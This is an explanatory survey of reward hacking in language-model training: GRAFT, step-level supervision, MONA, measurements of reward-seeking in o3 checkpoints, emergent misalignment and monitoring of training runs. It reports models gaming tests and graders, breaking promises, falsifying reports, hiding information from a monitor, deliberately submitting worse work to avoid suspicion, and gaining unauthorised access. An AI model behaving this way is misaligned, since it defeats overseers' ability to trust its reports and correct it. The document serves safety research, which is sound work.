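GRAFT's largest test used a 32-billion-parameter model and tasks of up to 64 turns. The model learned by imitating recorded attempts, half of which contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those hacks. A prompt then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, and it never did. A model trained only on honest attempts cheated on about 30% and solved about as many tasks honestly. Without that prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

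These experiments don't test GRAFT in reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the problem is worst. The reinforcement-learning experiments all used single-response tasks, and the long-task experiment used fixed recordings, which don't change as the model discovers new hacks. The monitors were also simple rules rather than the AI judges that a developer would probably use.

GRAFT can fail in several other ways. If the complete model comes to cheat on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the forget set and disappear with it. The fourth step needs tasks that offer no way to cheat, which may be hard to find for realistic work. The experiments with the smallest model had no such tasks, so they reused the ordinary ones and penalised flagged attempts. Without the fourth step, performance in those experiments fell to almost zero in two of the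 six environments. In the puzzle experiment, leaving the step out made no clear difference.

### The case for judging steps

GRAFT still trains on the final result. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, the research organisation Ought argued for a bigger change. The essay proposes breaking long tasks into short steps that make sense individually, and training AI by judging each step on its merits. People similarly often trust work because they understand how it was done, even if they have never seen similar work succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts.

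Stuhlmüller and Byun expected two benefits from judging each step. Developers could train models for work whose results arrive too late to use, such as forecasts of a policy's effects over decades. And a model can't learn to manipulate a measure of the outcome if nobody trains it on one. But they conceded that training a whole system on its results almost always improves any single measure of performance, and that vision and language systems had already moved in that direction. A commenter on their essay doubted that companies would resist the pressure to train everything else that way.

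Early experiments supported part of the case for judging each step. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using school mathematics problems. Feedback on final answers produced about as many correct answers and needed less labelling, but many of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. Reducing these errors required feedback on steps, or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. In the best system, 3.4% of correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14% in the best earlier work.

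A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions and trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct. They scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities for its steps, which gave the probability that all of them were correct. They had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when they used a reward model that judged only complete solutions.

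That experiment used the step-level model only to select among finished solutions, so it doesn't show how reliable the model would be if a policy were trained against it and learned to produce steps that the model overrates. Multiplying the predictions also works less well for long tasks. Ten steps that each have a 98% chance of being correct give a score of 0.82, but 60 such steps give 0.30, so a sound long solution can score lower than a doubtful short one.

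### Why DeepSeek abandoned step-level reward models

DeepSeek-AI tried step-level reward models while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, giving three reasons. First, it is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labelling wasn't reliable enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a policy will learn to exploit any reward model, and retraining the reward model takes extra computing and complicates training.

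DeepSeek-AI found models that judge each step useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits Lightman's result. But it concluded that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation. R1-Zero's success with final answers alone then made the simpler approach look sufficient, at least for problems with an answer key. That success was weaker evidence about tasks without an answer key, for which Stuhlmüller and Byun had recommended judging steps.

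By 2026, much of the research on feedback for individual steps had moved to methods that infer it from final scores, such as PROVER and GACA. Some research still used separate judges to score steps, and both the study of logical reasoning and the newer form of distillation described earlier rely on feedback within an answer. Leading developers publish little about how they score steps in training. Their public reports describe close reading of a model's work mainly as a way to catch misconduct. For example, OpenAI monitors full records of Astra's activity, including its reasoning, and alerts people who can stop the work.

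Judging each step also isn't enough to prevent multi-step hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the rewards that follow it, so an agent learns steps that look good to the judge and set up a high score later. The judge approves the easy tests written at decision 10, and the agent gets further credit for writing them when the poor program passes them at decision 50.

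### Rewarding each step without looking ahead

MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, breaks that link. The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, which means that training looks only one step ahead while the judge looks further. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or an AI model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
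3. The trainer adds this approval to any reward that the step earns immediately.
4. The trainer adjusts the probability of that step using only this sum, then scores the next step in the same way.

In symbols, the credit for the action at step t changes from

$$\sum_{k=t}^{H} r_k \qquad\text{to}\qquad r^{I}_t+r^{A}_t$$

where r is the reward at a step, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Suppose an agent can write careful tests or easy ones, and then writes a program that earns reward for passing them.

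| First step | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Easy tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests over careful ones, while MONA does the opposite. If the overseer noticed no difference and gave both 0.8, ordinary training would still favour easy tests, but MONA would not push the agent either way. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack, as long as they don't prefer the step that prepares for it.

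Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to influence later situations or later rewards. It still has an incentive to impress the overseer with the current step, so MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear. Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour, since a model may have picked up bad habits elsewhere or may reach a hack by accident.

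### What the three tests found

In the first experiment, which resembles the example above, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem. Another copy of the model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The first model then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training differed from MONA only in that the reward for the program also counted towards the tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

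In the second test, the model reviewed artificial loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing nationality made no difference.

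In the loan test, the monitor's penalty may have done little to teach the model to hide information. In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still passed the information on in a hidden form. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The hidden channel therefore came from the reward for correct decisions.

The third test was a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, and the camera would then end the episode. An agent trained to plan far ahead learned to block the camera's view and score by pushing in both blocks. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended.

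In this test, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. When the overseer's approval was accurate, one step was enough. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all, but the hack returned if it looked too far. Even with large errors, some settings in between produced good behaviour. A developer would have to find those settings without being able to see every hack.

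Both tests with language models had only two steps, and the one longer test used a toy grid, so MONA's value for a 60-decision repair is still an extrapolation from these results. In the programming test, the researchers had to instruct the model to program badly at first, because it was already too good at the problems to improve much. They built a fourth environment, a series of auctions in which they expected ordinary training to teach agents to collude. The agents tried collusion but never settled on it, so the test could not show whether MONA helps.

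### When approval depends on results

An overseer who has trouble predicting whether a step will help might let the task continue and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan test. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application, and used the result as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to pass on nationality in a way that influenced the fixed copy, so the hack returned.

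VinePPO and PROVER, the credit-assignment methods described earlier, also judge a step by continuing from it and scoring the result. This makes training on the final score more efficient, but if a hack can earn that score, it also gives extra credit to the steps that prepare for the hack. Better credit assignment can therefore make reward hacking worse, though MONA's tests did not measure this effect for either method.

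Approval can depend on results to different degrees. In the safest form, the overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will usually be better to ask how useful the step looks if the agent finishes the task, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have made. An overseer can also consult better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market. However, a forecaster may notice a hidden hack and correctly predict a high score without mentioning it, and the overseer would then reward the hack.

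### What the overseer has to know in advance

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. If the approval equals the average score that the best possible policy would go on to earn, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the score that a human expert would go on to earn, MONA's policy does at least as well as the expert and can do better by choosing the most promising step each time. Both results assume perfectly accurate estimates, which nobody has for a long software task.

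A MONA policy inherits the overseer's mistakes. If a repair depends on 60 decisions and the overseer prefers the wrong option at 5% of them, a perfectly trained policy would make three wrong decisions in every repair. More training wouldn't correct them, because failed tests at the end don't affect how earlier decisions are trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning could discover all three mistakes, given enough attempts. It could also discover a move like AlphaGo's, which an overseer would probably have rejected.

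Changing the size of each step gives some control over this trade-off. An overseer may not know whether opening a particular file will help, but may be able to judge a complete diagnosis of a fault or a finished edit. Larger steps need fewer judgements and let the agent choose how to complete each one, but they also leave more room for hacks that fit inside a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, and smaller steps if a single one could do serious harm. They don't know how small the steps would need to be for a model far more capable than its overseer.

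In January 2025, MONA's creators advised against using it on the systems of the time, because they considered those systems weak enough for developers to detect hacks and correct the reward. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Agents now work for much longer without supervision, which strengthens the argument for limiting what they can learn from results. Longer tasks also make the overseer's job harder, because the value of an early step in a day-long task may not be clear until the end.

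## Does training on judged outcomes teach a model to please its judge?

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but the same behaviour can have different causes. In one experiment, a game-playing program earned a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, which looked the same as seeking the coin until researchers moved the coin.

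The repair agent could go wrong in the same way. One version might try to produce a working program, while another tries to work out what the tests check and pass them. When the tests reward a working program, both versions write the same repairs, so they get the same scores and updates. When the tests are wrong, the version that aims to pass them scores higher.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this aim *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes its judge rewards. The judge can be a reward model in training, a grader in a test or a monitor in everyday use. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that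 rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Moving the coin around during training would teach the game-playing program to look for it. Reward-seeking has no equally simple fix, because the judge's approval is the reward in every training task. A model that correctly predicts what its judge will approve always scores well, so training has no error to correct.

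Such a model may behave well while a competent judge is watching, but Højmark and colleagues worry about what it does when the judge is absent, mistaken or unable to affect it. It may also do well on safety tests because it has learned what their graders reward, which would make good results less reassuring.

### Seeking reward, hacking it and noticing the judge

A model can hack its reward without seeking it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that the program had no concept of a judge to please. A coding model that marks difficult tests as "skip" purely out of habit is similar.

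A model can also seek reward without hacking it. Meinke, one of the researchers behind the reward-seeking study, describes a model that sees it could write the expected test results directly into its code, but solves the task properly because it predicts that a grader would notice. The developers get the behaviour they wanted only while the model expects to be caught.

Researchers call it *metagaming* when a model reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario its task describes. For example, an agent repairing a program might remark that its task looks like a test, then fix the program for the user's sake. That agent is metagaming, but it isn't reward-seeking or hacking. If the task mentions a reviewer who scores readability, a model can write to please that reviewer without metagaming.

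A low rate of hacking doesn't rule out reward-seeking, and a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal it. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts. They took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they must sometimes have taken such actions without mentioning the grader.

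### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

The most direct test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models often recognise this as a test. When researchers gave GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the grader and the user wanted different coding styles, it identified the conflict as a test and followed the user. Its choice could reflect loyalty to the user or an attempt to impress whoever set the test.

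Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, instead changed what the model believed before it saw any task:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite. A second description swapped the preferences.
2. A language model expanded each description into thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents covered what each authority rewards and left out how AI models respond, so a model couldn't simply imitate them.
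3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of documents, about 20 million tokens per copy.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

The measure of reward-seeking is the *grader gap*:

$$\text{grader gap}=r_1-r_2$$

Both terms are rates at which the same style, such as double quotation marks, appears in programs. The first, r₁, is the rate for the copy that believes the grader prefers the style and the other authority prefers the opposite. The second, r₂, is the rate for the copy with the reverse beliefs. If r₁ is 70% and r₂ is 40%, the gap, r₁ − r₂, is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero means either that the two authorities have equal influence or that neither has any.

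The documents need to give the authorities opposing preferences, so that a model has no reason to assume they agree. In early trials, the documents gave the preferences of only one authority, and models inferred what the others wanted. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that serves its users might likewise do what the grader rewards because it assumes that its users want the same thing.

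The main results use log-odds, which is log(p / (1 − p)) for a rate p. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% is a much larger change than a rise from 50% to 59%. This matters because a style can't become much more common if a model already uses it nearly all the time.

### What changed during o3's training

The researchers tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They used three pairs of coding styles that don't affect whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks, and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pairing of styles and authorities in both directions.

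The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints simply learned the documents better, since that should have widened all the gaps.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

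| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. In one attempt, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that its own responses are usually graded on passing tests. It then decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. In another test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

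The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. The model became much more honest, however, after learning that the grader rewards honesty. It is encouraging that its conduct could still improve so much, but the improvement depended on what the model believed about the grader, and a different belief could reverse it.

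The rise was pronounced on short Python problems and the promise-breaking task. On coding tasks with a moral dilemma and on longer programming exercises, the gap grew for some pairings but was uncertain or slightly negative for others. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the model may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks. The result also comes from a single training run, and none of the checkpoints was a finished product.

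### Testing the measure on models with known aims

A grader gap is meaningful only if the method can identify which authority a model is trying to please. To check this, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the authority for each model. For the model trained to please the grader, the grader's gap over users was 81 points.

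The results for the user-pleasing model were less clear. On three of the four sets of tasks, its gap slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model and gpt-oss-120b's existing tendency to favour the grader. Its gaps still moved towards users compared with the original model, so the method detected the direction of the change. A developer should therefore trust a change in the gap more than the gap's exact size or sign.

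A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack coding tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, and Redwood had reported that this model learned hacking less thoroughly. The hacks these models had practised did not appear in the documents, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

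### An attempt to find the effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, a thoroughly documented open model. Olmo 3's developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers, so anyone could compare them. The attempt did not find the effect that Højmark and colleagues had found in o3. It was a course project, but its code, documents and results are public, and outsiders can't get these for o3.

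One possible explanation is that Olmo's reinforcement learning was too short or too narrow to favour reward-seeking, but OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training for a direct comparison. Another possible explanation is that the two models had different tendencies before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning most strengthens tendencies that are already common. Two models could then respond differently to similar training.

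*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured a related behaviour, how often Olmo mentions that it may be in a test. This was rare during pretraining (about 1%), rose with training on example answers, fell sharply with direct preference optimisation and rose again with reinforcement learning. The rate roughly doubled between two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that differed only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make Olmo mention tests more often, but a model can mention a test without trying to please its judge.

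The measurement could also have missed the effect. It works only if the model absorbs the documents, recalls them during the task and connects the grader they describe with its own judge. A failure at any step would shrink the gap, even in a reward-seeking model. The small rise in the Kimi hacker shows that the method can produce weak results even when researchers have deliberately trained a model to hack.

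The Olmo result is evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiers does not always produce detectable reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about o3, because the model and training were different and the sensitivity of the test may have been too. A much more informative test would compare several open models that differ only in how varied their reinforcement learning was.

### Why varied training may favour pleasing the judge

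Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a framework for analysing such comparisons, called *trait selection decomposition*. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it against several training set-ups and models.

The policy-gradient rule gives a simple example of such a pressure. Suppose a trait appears in a share p of attempts, and attempts succeed at rate q₁ with the trait and q₀ without it. If the baseline is the average score, the average net push towards the trait per attempt is

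$$p(1-p)(q_1-q_0)$$

If the repair agent thinks about its grader in 2% of attempts, and succeeds 50% of the time when it does and 30% otherwise, training's push toward this trait is about 0.004. Once half of all attempts have the trait, the push is 0.05, about 13 times as strong. A trait associated with success therefore spreads slowly at first and then quickly, even if it doesn't cause the success. If the agent thinks about its grader mainly when it is also being careful, training reinforces both.

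The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of 10,000 successful attempts rely on a general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, and the rest rely on habits that each help in only one environment. With 10 environments, each local habit is reinforced 990 times and the general strategy 100 times. With 1,000 environments, each local habit is reinforced only about 10 times, while the general strategy is still reinforced 100 times.

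In this example, the general strategy overtakes the local habits at about 100 environments. If the strategy started out ten times rarer, it would need about 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and more careful toy model, found a similar trade-off: enough variety made up for a rare starting tendency. As a reader commented on *Physics of RL*, the argument works only if success in one environment makes the strategy more likely in others.

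A model can succeed on every kind of task by pleasing the judge, but working out what the user wants and doing it also succeeds wherever the judge is right. Training on varied tasks therefore favours both strategies over narrow habits. Which one the model learns depends on how often the judge is wrong and which tendency the model starts with. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training may favour, and describes it as far from certain that any of them will arise.

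### When hacking spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025. They taught a pretrained model about ways to hack rewards, using either synthetic documents or instructions in the prompt, and then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to hack. It also cooperated with people who had harmful aims, pretended to share its developers' values and tried to sabotage work on AI safety, although the training rewarded none of these behaviors.

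After standard safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved on agent tasks. Preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting* all worked better. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With this prompting, the model still learned to hack, but hacking no longer led to other misconduct.

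Inoculation prompting is based on the idea that training reinforces a behaviour together with the motive that produced it (Puria, 2026, *Puria's Shortform*). If the prompt permits hacking, a hack can come from a willingness to follow instructions, and in that case training doesn't strengthen a wish to cheat. But Puria warns that researchers can't yet tell in advance whether this will happen. Training might still strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to the kinds of tasks that used the prompt.

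Puria has a similar worry about removing information about grading from a model's training data. Current models tend to follow automated graders to the letter but seem to make more effort to understand what people want. Puria suggests, without experimental evidence, that a model that knew less about automated graders might find it harder to distinguish them from people, and might then follow people's instructions just as literally.

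*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also found some of this spread in several open models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo that had learned about hacks from synthetic documents. Misconduct was more common in runs where the model reasoned about its hacks. Both this study and Anthropic's gave models a head start on hacking, so they show that hacking can spread but not how often it does in ordinary training.

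### Rewarding good conduct

If bad habits can spread from one kind of task to others, good ones might too. In June 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment on this. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), a Chinese technology report, OpenAI trained one model on 95% ordinary reinforcement-learning data and 5% data that rewarded beneficial traits. It trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of compute. The 5% covered 15 traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in 12 fields, including medicine, education and law.

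In one scenario, a user is writing an article about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find the clinical studies that the model mentioned earlier. The model should admit that it can't verify the studies and withdraw the claim, instead of supplying another plausible reference. OpenAI tested the trained models on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and the training improved performance on over 80% of them.

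In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with public models and data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt, or 51,200 attempts in all. The model improved in fields left out of training and on general alignment tests. It also resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. Results on two newer models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough to improve them or they already behaved well.

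These experiments show that rewarding good conduct can change behaviour well beyond the training tasks. They don't show why the models behave better, because a reward-seeking model would also score higher if it had learned that graders like honesty. Giving the trained models opposite beliefs about what their grader rewards would help to show whether they are honest only to please it. A model that stayed honest when it believed its grader rewarded dishonesty would be much more trustworthy than one that didn't.

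### How much applies to released models

The strongest measurements of reward-seeking come from o3 checkpoints without safety training and from models that researchers built to hack or to please a particular authority. In one measurement of a released model, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader by 33 points on one coding style, but a preference about how to write a list is very different from dishonesty.

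Later training may remove such a tendency or only hide it. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who examined o3's reasoning calls this the biggest open question, but argues, partly from qualitative impressions, that the tendency is "definitely not completely undone" in later models.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, add evidence from models' internal activity. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads this activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted in the discussion under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, grader awareness in those models was concentrated in certain coding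 environments, especially those with graders that were easy to exploit. It usually seemed to be a passive expectation of being graded, but the models sometimes seemed to act on it.

Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with grader awareness. The model's training reward fell, so the activity was helping it score well. But its behavior changed mostly in superficial ways, such as showing fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and they saw no sharp rise in serious misconduct. Grader awareness was also weaker in ordinary use than in training. Some of the tested snapshots differed from the released models, so these results apply only approximately to the released versions.

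More finished models have also tried to cheat their judges. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. An Anthropic system card describes a Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly far less likely to cheat (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). But this could be because they have better aims or because they expect graders to be better at catching them.

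Meinke believes current models are broadly reward-seeking, and cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. This is plausible, but one incident isn't enough to rule out other explanations, such as that the models were too persistent in finishing a task.

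It is also unclear how much reward-seeking makes a model harder to correct. A model that values approval for its own sake may change readily when its judge changes. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the researchers who measured the tendency in o3, suggests that the strongest reason for concern applies to a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. Such a model could learn to give the right answers in training without giving up its other aim. The grader gap can't be used to distinguish these two kinds of model, because both do what they believe the judge rewards.

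## How can developers tell whether a training run is going wrong?

Average reward, the first number developers see during training, rises both when the model improves and when it learns to exploit its judge. To tell which is happening, developers need a second measurement that training doesn't optimise. If they add it to the reward, the model learns to satisfy it too. Even using it to choose which runs to keep makes it slightly less reliable, because runs that happen to exploit its flaws are more likely to be kept.

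### What each measurement can show

| Quantity | Common warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | A sudden jump | Bad habits the starting model already had |
| Entropy, the variety in the model's choice of tokens | A steady fall towards zero | Varied answers that share one flaw |
| Answer length | Many answers cut off at the limit | Faults that don't affect length |
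| Share of groups with identical scores | A rise | Whether the attempts were honest |
| Gradient norm, the size of the proposed updates | A spike | Slow, smooth drift |
| Scores from a held-out judge | A fall while the training score rises | Flaws that both judges share |
| Samples read by people | Anything odd | Rare faults and persuasive errors |

KL divergence measures how much the outputs have changed, not whether the change is good. Suppose the starting model opens one answer in ten by praising the user. Training it to do so every time, with nothing else changed, increases the KL divergence by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Training it to always use a harmless opening that was equally common would add the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a model can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on its overall KL divergence.

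Entropy is just as ambiguous. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 86% and 14% has an entropy of about 0.4 nats, and one at 99% and 1% has about 0.06. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, treats a fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign that the model is starting to give the same answer every time. But entropy also falls in healthy training, as successful answers become more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it fell in every experiment. Two of the runs, with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, had nearly the same entropy at each step, yet the larger batch produced a much better model.

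*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on tasks of more than 75 turns, treats falling entropy as a collapse only if the outcome reward has also stopped rising. When both happen, it restores a saved version of the model and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied output.

The share of groups with identical scores shows how many groups teach the model nothing. With 16 attempts and a success rate of p, it is

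$$p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}$$

which is 44% at a success rate of either 5% or 95%, and almost zero at 50%. The average score distinguishes the first two cases, but neither number shows whether a model that succeeds 95% of the time is solving the tasks or cheating on them. In experiments with agents, *RAGEN-2* (2026) found that the spread of scores had almost no correlation with entropy (−0.14) or answer length (0.12). A developer who tracks only those two could miss that the scores no longer contain anything to learn from.

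Longer answers can reflect better reasoning, as they did for R1-Zero, so the share of answers cut off at the length limit is often a more useful warning sign than the average length. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable when this share reached 10% to 15%, and that performance didn't recover by itself. In their most stable runs with a model of the same size, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

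### Why a second judge has to be different

A held-out judge is useful only if it makes different errors from the judge used in training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a small language model trained to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human judgements for each task. Raters from the company that supplied those judgements then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

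The summarization model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. More ratings from the same people would only have confirmed the model's apparent success. Counting the copied sentences exposed the problem, as did comparing the model with a trivial program that always copied the first three sentences of the source. Raters preferred the trivial program, 55% to 45% for Reddit posts and 60% to 40% for news.

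People who read samples can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but they can't read many samples. A fault in 1% of answers has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, and a fault in 0.1% has only a 10% chance. Wen and colleagues found that readers also miss errors that the model has learned to make convincing.

### The reversed reward of 2019

The same OpenAI team had a much worse failure while training a model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. Raters chose the best of four continuations and had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. Training should have maximised the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

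While reorganising the code, someone introduced an error that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was trained to seek the lowest scores while staying close to natural language. It soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The reversed reward favoured such text because raters marked it down, and the better they were at doing so, the stronger the effect became.

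The run continued overnight, and the researchers discovered the problem only when training had finished. Several standard measurements would probably have looked normal. The text was fluent, the KL penalty was still working, and a graph of the reversed reward would have risen as in a successful run. Reading a single sample would have revealed the fault, but nobody with the power to stop the run was reading any. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every rater a way to stop training, similar to the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

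### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some of the people who tested the GPT-4o update before its release noticed a problem. OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their doubts and anger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

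OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main reward and gains 1.5 on user ratings. If user ratings have 20% of the weight and the main reward has the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.5 points. At 50%, it raises the total by 0.25, and training starts to encourage it.

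Before the release, OpenAI had evidence from three main sources:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.
- In trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

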